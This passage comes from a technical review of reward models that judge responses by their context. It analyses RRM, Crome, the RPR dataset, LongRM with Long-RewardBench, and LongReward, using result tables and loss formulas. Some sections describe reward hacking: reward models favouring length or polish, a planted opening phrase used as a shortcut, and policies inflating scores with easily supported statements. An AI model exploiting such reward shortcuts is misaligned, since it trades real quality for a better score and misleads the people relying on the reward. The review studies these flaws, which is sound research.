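Here $m$ is 1 if the response is on topic and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one. The long satay recipe gets 7, the short sesame recipe gets 6, and any borrowed response gets 0. This model ranks every mixed pair correctly and gives tied responses equal scores, but it still ranks the two recipes by length, so the added pairs limit the shortcut to on-topic responses without removing it.

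As Lu and colleagues found with CARP, topical match is also a poor guide to which on-topic response is better. Borrowing responses from similar conversations would make RRM's pairs harder. To reject a recipe for a slow noodle stew, for example, the model would have to use the word "quick" in the request. But the closer the borrowed response comes to answering the request, the less certain its label becomes.

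### Results for RRM

RRM raised average RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2% for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that takes both responses as a single input. Accuracy rose by 14.0 points on Chat-Hard and 5.4 on Safety, but fell by 4.0 on Reasoning. Many Chat-Hard pairs contain a correct answer and a polished answer to a different instruction, so much of the Chat-Hard gain could come from better detection of off-topic responses.

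Liu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on responses that each reward model had ranked. On AlpacaEval-2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. ODIN, a method that only separates length from quality, reached 48.3%, achieving more than three-quarters of that gain. Dropping the tied pairs made little difference, lowering the win rate to 51.7% and raising the MT-Bench score from 8.31 to 8.44.

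The most direct evidence that RRM weakens a response-only shortcut comes from a test in which Liu and colleagues planted one. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen responses and retrained both RRM and the ordinary model. In best-of-N selection, RRM picked responses with this opening less often than the ordinary model did. The test covered only a planted shortcut, and it doesn't show that RRM uses more of the context.

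RRM has since become a common baseline. Later studies have reproduced its average gain, but not the changes in individual categories. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, retrained it on UltraFeedback with the same base model and joint reading. Reasoning rose by 1.4 points and Safety fell by 2.8, the reverse of the original pattern. Lu and colleagues' 9B models showed a larger reversal in the same direction.

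RRM's labelling rule might explain the losses in Safety. A refusal borrowed from another conversation can be the right reply to a harmful request, but RRM labels it as worse than a harmful answer written for that request. Removing refusals from the borrowed responses would test this.

### Crome: changing one attribute at a time

Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, uses a language model to create pairs of responses that differ in one relevant attribute. For each training question, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five attributes that should decide which answer is better. When a user asked for a table of two causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. The model then rewrites the rejected response to improve one attribute, or the chosen response to worsen one, changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite is paired with its original, and the better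 of the two is labelled as preferred.

These pairs are more precise than RRM's, but they usually isolate a property of the response. If Gemini removes the cooking time from the sesame recipe, a reward model can tell the result is worse in almost any conversation. An edit that added peanut butter to the recipe would come closer to testing the allergy. But the model could fit that pair by learning that peanuts make recipes worse for everyone, because Crome doesn't supply a matching conversation in which peanuts make the recipe better.

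Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. For a reward gap $\Delta$, the loss on a tie is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This is lowest, at 0.693, when the gap is zero, and rises to 1.13 for a gap of 2. (The paper's formula for the total loss has an extra minus sign, which would reward large gaps. The text makes clear that this is a misprint.)

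Like RRM's ties, these ties don't stop a model from using shortcuts to choose between on-topic answers. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only when the answer's content is relevant. The model can still prefer one relevant answer to another because it has bullet points.

### Results and ablations for Crome

The table gives RewardBench accuracy for 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, averaged over three training runs. The joint models take both responses as input together, and the separate models use the Bradley–Terry loss.

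| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, standard | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 | 81.22 |
| Joint, RRM | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 | 82.54 |
| Joint, Crome | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 | 87.84 |
| Separate, standard | 97.26 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 | 79.14 |
| Separate, RRM | 97.21 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 | 83.46 |
| Separate, Crome | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 | 85.46 |

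Crome's average score was higher than RRM's in all six comparisons, including those with two smaller base models, by 1.1 to 5.5 points. Its gains were most consistent in Safety, ranging from 6.5 to 12.4 points. On Chat-Hard, it did worse than RRM in three of the six comparisons. This makes sense if Chat-Hard rewards topical match, because RRM trains models to prefer an on-topic response over one borrowed from another prompt, and Crome doesn't.

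Crome also did better on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench examples in ways that should leave the preference unchanged, such as by paraphrasing them or adding typos. The joint Crome model scored 72.7%, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for the standard model. This shows that the model is less sensitive to wording, but not that it is more sensitive to relevant changes in the context.

Srivastava and colleagues also trained Crome with different kinds of tied pair. Every version with ties did better than the one with only the attribute edits. Ties under unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties kept the original question, and Gemini rewrote the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one while keeping the rejected answer's style. These ties target shortcuts the model uses when both answers are on topic, which ties under unrelated questions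 can't address. However, the contents never match perfectly, so some of the tie labels are wrong.

Crome's lead over RRM also depends on the generator. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote the edits, the lead fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues emphasise that a lead remained and attribute it to the causal method. But since the lead roughly halved, much of it may come from information the generator supplies about what makes a good answer. Having Gemini relabel ordinary pairs at similar expense would be a useful control.

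The safety results for best-of-N selection are less encouraging than the RewardBench scores. The selected response to a harmful prompt was harmful more often with 32 candidates than with two, under both Crome and the standard model. The increase was smaller with Crome (from 32.2% to 39.4%) than with the standard model (from 32.8% to 42.1%).

### Opposite labels for the same two responses

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces the RPR ("reasonable preference reversal") dataset. In one example, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response emphasises nutrition and history, and the other emphasises economics. The first is better if the student is taking a nutrition class, and the second is better if the student is preparing for a business competition.

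Pitis and colleagues made the dataset in four steps:

1. They took 42,000 requests without a single correct answer from UltraFeedback.
2. For each request, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two good responses, each better on one criterion. The instructions discouraged direct opposites, such as brevity and detail.
3. GPT-4 Turbo then checked the results against five requirements, with instructions to reject doubtful cases. About 32,000 remained.
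4. For each criterion, it wrote a scenario of at most 100 words that implied the criterion without stating it, and checked the scenarios as well.

If either half of a case failed, Pitis and colleagues dropped the whole case. This left 10,167 training cases and 1,000 test cases, and no request appears in both sets. Each case comes in two versions, one with the criteria and one with the scenarios. The researchers themselves labelled 100 examples of each version without seeing the dataset's labels, and agreed with those labels on 97% of the criteria examples and 95% of the scenario examples.

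For training, they randomly drew one half of each case from each version. If the draws were independent, about half of the response pairs appeared with both labels. A model could in principle memorise the winners in the remaining pairs, but no general rule about responses would help, because chance decided which response won. A training set therefore doesn't need both halves of every case, as long as the halves it contains are balanced.

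### What training on RPR changed

Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a public 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model on these examples and 13,333 ordinary UltraFeedback pairs. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the original when both are given the context.

| Test set | Form of the context | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR criteria | A stated criterion | 86.7 | 98.5 |
| RPR scenarios | A scenario that implies one | 74.9 | 96.2 |
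| Multifaceted Bench | A system prompt | 67.9 | 78.7 |
| RPR, relabelled for five users | A user profile | 70.7 | 80.3 |
| RewardBench | A general standard for each subset | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4's guess at the context | 79.3 | 78.1 |

Without the criteria or scenarios, both models score about 51% on RPR, as they should. The original model already made some use of the scenarios, since at 74.9% accuracy it would keep its choice in at most about half of the cases, compared with 81% for Dou and colleagues' HH-RLHF model. After training, the model's accuracy on the scenarios matches the human check, so RPR can hardly measure further progress.

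The gains on system prompts and user profiles are more informative because the model hadn't trained on either. The profiles can also come from a user's past choices: when GPT-4 Turbo inferred each profile from 32 preferences, the trained model reached 76.2%, close to the 80.3% it got with the original profile. But on Chatbot Arena, where real people expressed preferences in ordinary conversations, training on RPR didn't help when GPT-4 had to guess the context.

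Supplying a context with each training pair isn't enough if the model can usually predict the label without it. The best evidence comes from a comparison of training sets. Pitis and colleagues trained a second model on 40,000 pairs from the Preference Collection, in which every pair has a written criterion. The criterion seldom matters there, since the original Mistral model gets 89.4% on the matching test set without it and 91.5% with it. Training on this data lowered accuracy on Multifaceted Bench from 67.9% to 64.1%, while training on the RPR mixture raised it to 78.7%.

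On RewardBench with added contexts, the two models scored almost the same, 87.0% and 87.1%. This is a reason for caution about every remedy supported mainly by a RewardBench gain, including RRM and Crome.

### Contexts that must overrule quality

Pitis and colleagues also tried contexts that should reverse a model's usual preferences. In one, they told the model that the user wanted bad examples and that poor responses should score higher. A model that followed this instruction would agree with the original labels much less than half the time. On Chatbot Arena pairs, the original Mistral model agreed with the labels in 64.8% of cases and the RPR-trained model in 51.8%, so training weakened the usual preference but did not reverse it. Training worked better on Preference Bench, the test set for the Preference Collection, where agreement fell from 50.5% to 29.3%.

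One likely reason is that both responses in an RPR case are good, so the scenario never has to outweigh a clearly better-written answer. In the noodle conversation, the context has to outweigh the satay recipe's greater detail.

Crome's rewriting could supply the missing cases. A developer could have a language model make the suitable response in an RPR case shorter or less polished, and keep the label if people still prefer that response in that scenario. To judge each case correctly, a reward model would then have to give the context more weight than the difference in style.

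### Shared words as a new shortcut

Synthetic pairs can also teach a new shortcut. GPT-4 Turbo wrote RPR's criteria and responses together, so the right response often repeats words from its criterion. In the pizza example, the business scenario mentions "economic benefits" and the matching response discusses the topic from "an economic perspective". A model could get this case right by using the context only for a finer topical match, choosing the response that shares more words with the scenario.

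This rule would fail in the noodle conversation, because the satay response shares the word "peanut" with the turn about the allergy, and the right response leaves out what that turn mentions. Pitis and colleagues don't report how well word overlap alone would do on their test set, though this would be easy to measure. The gain on Multifaceted Bench doesn't show whether the model relies on word overlap, since each response there also answered a particular system prompt and may repeat its words.

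Crome is partly protected against a similar problem because Gemini's rewrites are preferred when they improve a response and rejected when they worsen one, so a model can't succeed just by recognising Gemini's style. The model could still learn to recognise deliberate damage, such as a missing step in an otherwise careful recipe, which may differ from the mistakes policies make.

### Cost and label errors

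RRM's training data is the easiest to prepare because it needs no new text, although training then covers 3.4 times as many pairs. Crome uses a language model to write about ten rewrites for each of UltraFeedback's 60,000 pairs, about 600,000 in all, and its filter keeps less than a quarter of the generated pairs. The steps described for RPR add up to roughly 210,000 calls to GPT-4 Turbo, about 19 for each case kept.

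In return, RPR's labels are much cleaner. If 5% of its scenario labels are wrong, a model that reads the scenarios can lower its average loss from 0.693 to about 0.20. On HH-RLHF pairs where the context decides the preference, the earlier estimate of label noise allowed a reduction only to 0.557. Every RPR case also depends on its scenario or criterion, so pairs in which the context makes no difference don't dilute the incentive to read it. But the error rate is low partly because Pitis and colleagues removed ambiguous cases, and they acknowledge that the remaining ones are rather easy to judge once the context is known.

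### Moving the deciding detail into earlier turns

RPR is mostly in English and contains only single-turn requests. Each prompt starts with an instruction to judge the response by the criteria or context that follow, then gives the scenario and the conversation. The model therefore learns to use context that is explicitly marked as relevant, but nothing in the noodle conversation marks the early remark about the allergy as important. More recent benchmarks, such as EVALUESTEER and RMGAP, vary descriptions of the user or the request itself, but they are mainly used for testing.

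Developers could adapt RPR to put the context in earlier turns without writing new responses. For example, the student could mention the business competition in the first turn, discuss something else for three turns, and then ask for the pizza essay. The original label should still hold, though someone would need to check that the added turns hadn't changed it.

The dataset would also need cases in which a similar remark shouldn't change the preference. If the user says her brother is allergic to peanuts but she is cooking only for herself, the satay is fine. With both kinds of case in the training data, a model that penalises satay whenever an allergy comes up would do no better than one that never penalises it.

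## Reward models for long contexts

The longer HH-RLHF contexts that Dou and colleagues labelled start at 300 tokens. A legal document, a codebase or the history of an agent (a language model that carries out a task by calling tools) can be tens of thousands of tokens long. The relevant segment is then a tiny share of the input and harder for attention to pick out.

Suppose the mention of the peanut allergy takes up 12 tokens, and one attention head scores each of them 5 points above every other token. Those 12 tokens get 86% of the head's weight in a 300-token context but 2.7% in a 64,000-token context, because softmax also gives weight to the other tokens, which now number 63,988 instead of 288. The 12 tokens' scores would have to be another 5.4 points higher to get back to 86%.

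Most preference data are short and provide little training in judging responses that depend on a long context. Having people read 100,000 tokens before comparing two answers is too expensive at scale.

### Long-RewardBench

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, a benchmark for this problem. It has 1,900 items with contexts of roughly 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The items cover questions about documents, summaries, safety, learning from examples in the context, citations, code and mathematics. In 1,000 items the model picks the better of two responses, and in the other 900 it ranks two to four responses.

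Tang and colleagues used automatic measures to set the correct answers. They took questions with reference answers from existing datasets, had language models respond, and scored each response against the reference. For summaries they used ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping word sequences. To get worse responses, they often damaged the input by removing the documents that held the answer, cutting off part of the source, or adding thousands of distracting tokens.

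This makes labels easy to produce, but a damaged input can leave traces in the response. A language model that never received the right document may write that it can't find the answer, and a judge could reject that response without reading the context. Tang and colleagues don't report accuracy with the context removed, which would show how many items have this problem.

The score expected from random guessing depends on the format, and for rankings also on the scoring rule. The paper's results table gives the probability of guessing the whole order correctly, but its appendix defines the score as the share of positions that are correct.

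| Format | Items | Chance if the whole order must be right | Chance if each position counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Rank two | 300 | 50% | 50% |
| Rank three | 300 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Rank four | 300 | 4.2% | 25% |
| All items | 1,900 | 37.5% | 43.4% |

Tang and colleagues' best trained judge scores 43.9% overall, which is clearly better than guessing under the first rule but not under the second. They probably used the first rule, because under the second all their trained judges would do worse than chance at ranking three or four responses. Results for pairs of responses are easier to interpret.

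### Accuracy at different lengths

In a preliminary study, Tang and colleagues tested four judges, two of them with 70 billion parameters, on questions about a single document and on synthetic reasoning problems. Each task had 150 pairs in each of seven length ranges. Most judges did well below 1K tokens, and one 70B judge was right on nearly every document question. At 4K, all four scored below 50%, and none was consistently above 50% at greater lengths. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems at 128K.

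Tang and colleagues call these accuracies near-random, but a judge that guessed on 150 pairs would almost always score between 42% and 58%, and never 0%, so many of the failures must have another cause. When the researchers read the judges' outputs, they found that judges often broke the required format or ignored the context, and that some explanations contradicted the verdict. An accuracy below 50% therefore probably reflects both wrong verdicts and missing ones, which the paper doesn't count separately.

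The drop is also less general than the preliminary study suggests. The next table gives accuracy on pairs from all the tasks.

| Context length | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Skywork-Critic-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 57.9 | 61.4 | 74.9 | 59.5 | 44.0 |
| 8K | 49.0 | 57.1 | 59.7 | 58.1 | 13.6 |
| 16K | 57.5 | 59.6 | 44.5 | 60.5 | 0 |
| 32K | 56.5 | 64.2 | 32.8 | 52.0 | 0 |
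| 64K | 64.7 | 69.8 | 45.7 | 59.0 | 0 |
| 128K | 80.9 | 80.8 | 36.5 | 42.6 | 0 |

Llama-3.3-70B scores below 50% from 16K onward, but Qwen2.5-72B never does, and both Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini score higher at 128K than at any other length. Longer contexts can't have made judging easier, so the items must differ between lengths. Questions about documents make up 46% of the benchmark's 128K items but only 12% of its 4K items, and most of the safety items are at 4K. Comparing judges at one length is therefore more reliable than comparing one judge across lengths. A cleaner test would keep the question and responses fixed and add increasing amounts of irrelevant text.

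### The attention analysis

Tang and colleagues attribute the failures to attention that doesn't connect the responses with the critical segments. They used a synthetic task in which they knew which facts supported the answer, and compared two measures:

- The first is the share of supporting tokens that rank among the $k$ most attended tokens of each head while the model writes.
- The second multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. It estimates how strongly the weight affects the probability of the correct answer.

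Supporting tokens scored high on the second measure, but the model gave them too little attention and gave irrelevant text too much.

This doesn't establish their explanation. If the supporting facts strongly affect the output, the model is still using them, and the low attention may just be a poor measure of that, as the dispute over whether attention explains a model's output would suggest. The second measure also uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether more attention would have helped. Both measures track attention from the text the model is writing, not from the responses it is evaluating, so neither measures the connection that is said to be missing.

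### How LongRM trains a judge

The training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the judge learns to reproduce assessments written by stronger models. The difficulty is getting reliable assessments for contexts that even strong models judge badly. Tang and colleagues get around it by judging a short context and lengthening it afterwards:

1. Weaker models answer questions about a long context that contains both clues and distractions.
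2. The pipeline keeps only the chunks needed to judge the answers.
3. A stronger model reads those chunks, the question and the reference answer, then writes an assessment and a score.
4. The pipeline puts the discarded chunks back, up to 128K tokens, and the judge in training learns to write the same assessment from the full context.

The label's accuracy depends on which chunks are selected. If a user mentions a peanut allergy in one chunk and says much later that a test has ruled it out, dropping the later chunk produces a wrong label, which is then attached to the full conversation.

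The second stage trains the judge to prefer verdicts that match their explanations. Several strong models score each response on its own, which prevents arbitrary comparisons between the two. Majority voting then selects the judgment with the most agreement as the good example, $J_w$, and ones with little agreement as the bad examples, $J_l$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|J_w|}\log \pi(J_w) - \frac{\beta}{V|J_l|}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log \pi\big(J_l^{(j)}\big) - \gamma\right)$$

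where $\pi(J)$ is the probability that the judge writes $J$ given the question, context and responses, $|J|$ is its length in tokens, and $V = 2$ is the number of bad examples. This resembles the Bradley–Terry loss, with the average log-probability of a written judgment in place of a reward. Tang and colleagues call the stage reinforcement learning, but it is a variant of DPO.

The text gives $\beta = 0.5$ and a margin $\gamma = 2.5$, but the list of hyperparameters gives $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. With the text's values, each token of the good judgment would have to be about 150 times as likely as each token of the bad ones to exceed the margin. With the list's values, it would only have to be 1.2 times as likely, so the list is almost certainly right.

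The second stage mixes 6,300 newly built examples with 80,000 public preference pairs to protect performance on short contexts. Both stages together take at most 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Tang and colleagues train discriminative models on their long-context pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

Unlike RPR's, the data described does not pair the same two responses with a second context that reverses which one is better. The judge practices ignoring irrelevant text, but it can still learn to recognize poorly grounded answers by how they usually sound, without checking them against the context.

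### Results of the training

The table shows accuracy on pairs before and after both stages, with RewardBench as the short-context test.

| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, before | 65.4 | 55.0 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 | 84.4 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, after | 65.4 | 55.4 | 54.8 | 48.2 | 52.6 | 73.9 | 84.3 |
| Selene-Mini-8B, before | 58.0 | 58.0 | 51.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 82.1 |
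| Selene-Mini-8B, after | 64.1 | 53.4 | 63.0 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 81.7 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 48.5 | 50.3 | 48.6 | 37.2 | 38.8 | 49.6 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 62.7 | 52.4 | 54.8 | 54.7 | 60.3 | 80.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 53.9 | 48.2 | 34.9 | 23.4 | 44.8 | 25.2 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 60.3 | 51.8 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 64.7 | 87.0 | 78.1 |

Many of the largest gains are in cells that started far below 50%, where better formatting alone could add a lot. Between 8K and 32K, the trained judges score only 48% to 63%. Judging by the percentages, the 16K column appears to rest on 146 pairs, which means a standard error of about 4 points. In that column, only one of the four trained judges, Selene-Mini at 63.0%, is clearly better than guessing. So in the middle of the range, there is little evidence that training produced good judgment rather than just validly formatted verdicts.

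The first stage provides roughly two-thirds of the gain. One control would be to train on the same output format with only short examples. If accuracy rose nearly as much, the padded contexts would be contributing little.

The effect on short contexts is small for three of the four judges, but Qwen3-8B loses 3.4 points on RewardBench.

Tang and colleagues say that their 8B judges outperform 70B ones. Their trained Qwen3-8B scores 43.9% overall, against 42.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, 40.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37.8% for Llama-3.3-70B. But its lead over Qwen2.5-72B comes entirely from the ranking items. On the pairwise items, Qwen2.5-72B scores 62.9% and the trained model 60.6%, when the published task scores are weighted by the number of pairs.

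Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8B discriminative model, gets 71.9% of the pairs right by the same weighting before any of this training, while the best judge in the paper gets 63.0%. After training, it gets 72.1% but scores lower on four of the seven tasks. Its overall score still rises from 50.1% to 52.4% because of the ranking items. GRM-Llama3-8B, the other discriminative model, gains 2.9 points overall but does worse on five tasks, so the claim that the method helps "across all tasks" is wrong.

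A discriminative model always returns a valid verdict, which probably explains part of its lead. It may also be relying on traces of the damaged inputs. Something looks wrong with the ranking items, because Skywork-Reward-V2 orders two responses correctly on only 41.0% of them, even though ordering two responses is the same task as choosing between them.

Tang and colleagues also used a trained judge to pick the better of two responses to each of 4,000 long prompts, then fine-tuned a policy on the chosen responses. Llama-3.1-8B's average on a long-context benchmark rose from 34.97 to 35.90 with the trained judge but fell to 34.56 with the untrained one. For Qwen3-8B, the trained judge added only 0.2 points.

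### Three explanations for the drop

A reward model may do badly on a long context because the input is longer than it was trained to handle, because it doesn't find the relevant segment, or because it finds the segment but doesn't use it to judge the response. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the experiments test some causes more than others.

The evidence on length is the most direct. Gemma-2-27B has a context window of about 8,000 tokens and scores 0% on contexts of 16K tokens or more. Tang and colleagues also extended the window of Con-J-Qwen2-7B from 32K to 128K tokens, once with YaRN, which rescales the model's position signals without training, and once by fine-tuning on long inputs. Both methods helped somewhat on long contexts, but they lowered RewardBench accuracy and left a strong length bias at 128K. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on a reward model for coding agents, reports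 a substantial gain from raising the window from 32K to 256K tokens, because the model could cover far more of each input. But window length can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.3-70B accepts 128K tokens and its accuracy falls well before that.

The best evidence for the second explanation comes from outside reward modelling. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested three current models on questions whose answer depends on a supporting sentence in a long text. All three were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle. The sentence is just as easy to understand there as at the end, so the models were probably failing to find it. However, the test did not involve comparing responses.

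The contradictory explanations that Tang and colleagues found fit the third case. If a judge writes that the user is allergic to peanuts and then chooses the satay, it has found the relevant segment but failed to use it. Tang and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

Their pipeline already identifies the critical chunks, so it could separate the second and third explanations. Researchers could give the same judge only those chunks, then the full context, then the full context with the chunks repeated just before the responses. An error on the chunks alone would mean the judge failed to use the information, while an error that appears with the full context and disappears when the chunks are repeated would mean it failed to find the information.

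### Scores in 2026

Current models do much better on Long-RewardBench. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested models on 243 of its pairs and counted unanswered items as wrong. GPT-5.6 got 82.7% with reasoning and 81.3% without, Claude Haiku 5.5 got 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 71.8%. Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities for fixed options without writing anything, got 70.8%. Two other decision models scored about 46%, but their windows hold only 32K tokens and they rejected most of the longest inputs. A reader who saw only the averages could easily mistake these length failures for poor judgment.

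Reasoning added just 1.4 points to GPT-5.6's score here, compared with 8.7 on JudgeBench, a benchmark of short but difficult pairs. With 243 items, the difference may be partly chance, but it suggests that more reasoning doesn't fix the remaining errors.

*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge the notes that a language model keeps as it reads a long input in pieces. The contexts run from 8K to 128K tokens. The judge compares two sets of notes and their outcomes. Guessing would score 50%, but a judge's unreadable outputs count as wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 74.75%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 71.63%.

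Long conversations were the hardest part. In one setting, both versions ended with a correct answer, but one had skipped some turns when updating its notes, much as an assistant might fail to write down an allergy and still answer correctly. All 13 judges scored below 50% in this setting. In a similar setting where the notes also had topic tags, Opus 4.5 reached 84.28%. The two settings use different memory systems, but a separate comparison with and without tags also found that tags helped. This is consistent with judges having trouble finding the relevant turn.

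### Rewards for agents

An agent's history is context when a reward model scores the next action, but it is the response being judged when the model scores the whole run. The second case is closer to the problem of long responses that *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests. Either way, the inputs are large. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), runs averaged 239 steps and 9.8 million tokens, or about 41,000 tokens per step.

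*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of runs, where both runs in a pair have the same tools and request. The judge Qwen-Plus had the highest average accuracy, 69.96%, and a 70B discriminative model reached 69.21%. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4K tokens, but several models scored below 50% on runs above 32K. As runs got longer, judges that read both at once lost accuracy faster than models that score each run separately, probably because their input is twice as long.

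Length explains only some of these errors, because the average run in every category is under 7,000 tokens. No single run exceeds 30,000 tokens, so the group above 32K must count both runs together and is probably small. Wang and colleagues describe a failure that looks more like neglect of the context. When the user changes the request partway through, weak judges often prefer the agent that completed the original plan. The message that should decide the comparison is in the middle of the run, and a long series of successful tool calls outweighs it.

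Judging whether a run succeeded at all seems easier. Subramanian reports that on AgentRewardBench, a set of runs by web agents, Opus 5.5 scores a successful run higher than a failed one 93% of the time, and the weakest decision models do so 87% of the time.

Some developers avoid a separate reward model for long inputs. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has a coding agent compare its own runs and uses the comparison to refine a reward based on software tests, while keeping every passing run's reward above every failing run's. *LongRLVR* adds a reward for selecting the right passages, which software can check against known answers. This raised a 14B model's score on one long-context test from 73.17 to 88.90. Both methods need something to check against, such as a test suite or a list of correct passages, and an ordinary conversation has neither.

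## Judges that pick out the relevant context before scoring

A judge can search a long conversation for the relevant passages before it scores a response. In a 64,000-token history, the turn that mentions the peanut allergy might be one of 500 of similar length. If the search finds that turn, the judge can check the recipes against it while reading only a few hundred tokens, and a person can see what the judge was given. AttnRM also uses a language model to mark relevant segments, but only during training, whereas the methods below select or restate the relevant context at scoring time.

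### Checking a response one statement at a time

*LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing language model, GLM-4, to score responses to questions about long documents. GLM-4 rates each response from 0 to 10 on helpfulness, logicality, faithfulness and completeness, and the reward is the average of the four ratings. It rates helpfulness and logicality from the question and response alone, so only half of the reward can depend on the document.

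Faithfulness takes three steps:

1. The judge lists the factual statements in the response, leaving out introductions and conclusions. It replaces pronouns so that each statement makes sense on its own.
2. A search model retrieves the five 128-token chunks of the document that are most relevant to each statement.
3. The judge reads the statement with its five chunks and gives it 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none.

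With $n$ statements and support values $a_i$, the faithfulness score is

$$F = \frac{10}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked when the Russian occupation of Kherson began and ended, and it wrote that Russia announced its withdrawal from the city on November 10, 2022. The model invented the day, since the source gives only the month. The search should find the passage about the withdrawal. Under the judge's instructions, a statement is partially supported if only minor parts are missing from the chunks, so this one would probably score 0.5. If the response's two other statements had full support, its faithfulness score would be 8.3, and the error would lower the final reward by about 0.4 points.

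In a response with 20 statements, the same error would lower the reward by only 0.06. A policy can therefore improve its score by adding statements that are easy to support, without removing the false one.

### What the search can miss

Five chunks contain at most 640 tokens, or 1% of a 64,000-token document. A true statement scores 0 if the search misses the supporting passage, and a false statement can get full marks if the search misses a passage that contradicts it. Suppose a contract sets a deadline of 31 March, and an amendment elsewhere extends "the date in clause 4" by two months. The statement "the deadline is 31 March" closely resembles the original clause but not the amendment, so the judge might receive only the clause. Zhang and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. They could measure it by having people select the chunks for a sample of statements and counting how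 many verdicts change.

Another problem in the noodle conversation is that "Toss the noodles in the peanut sauce" is an instruction, and nothing the user said supports it. The same is true of the instructions in the sesame recipe. If the judge treats such lines as factual statements, both recipes score close to 0, even if the search finds the turn that mentions the allergy.

A response can also be bad because it omits something, and a search based on the response's own statements can't reveal the omission. Another question in the paper asks for the three wishes of a character in a screenplay. An answer that gave only two of the wishes, both correctly, would still get 10 for faithfulness.

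The completeness score addresses this by starting from the document. The judge reads it in chunks of 4,096 tokens, extracts anything relevant to the question from each, and rates the response against the combined notes. This step is the most likely to catch the allergy, if the judge treats an old remark about peanuts as relevant to a quick dinner. But it reads each chunk separately, so it can miss a remark whose importance depends on another chunk. Even if the judge finds the allergy, completeness is only a quarter of the reward, and the satay could still get full marks for helpfulness.

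### How well LongReward worked

Zhang and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human preferences on 464 pairs of responses.

| Scoring method | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| Reward model without the document | 58.3 |
| GLM-4 comparing both responses with the full document | 57.1 |
| LongReward | 66.2 |
| LongReward without helpfulness | 63.1 |
| LongReward without logicality | 62.3 |
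| LongReward without faithfulness | 57.8 |
| LongReward without completeness | 57.8 |

LongReward's lead depends on both scores that use the document. Removing either one lowers agreement to the level of a reward model that never receives the document. The 464 pairs come from only 50 questions, so the figures are less certain than they would be if the pairs were independent.

The comparison with GLM-4 reading everything at once gives some support for selecting context, because both methods use the same model and judge the same four qualities. But LongReward also scores each quality separately and makes many more calls. Checking each statement against the full document would show how much the search contributes.

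Zhang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair for DPO. The table gives the average scores GPT-4o assigned on long-context tasks.

| How the training pairs were chosen | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| Reward model without the document | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| LongReward | 59.9 | 62.1 |

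The reward model without the document achieved 60% of LongReward's gain for GLM-4-9B but only a quarter for Llama, so the benefit of checking the document varied a lot between the two models. Two of the authors also compared anonymised answers to 50 questions. They preferred the answer from the Llama model trained with LongReward 27 times, and the answer from the version without preference training 4 times.

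Training also made the answers longer. The Llama model's average number of facts per response rose from 21.8 to 32.9, while the supported share rose only from 91.9% to 92.9%, so the number of unsupported facts per response rose from roughly 1.8 to 2.3. This is to be expected with a reward based on the proportion of supported statements, although the longer answers may still have been more useful.

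### Giving the judge citations or annotated examples

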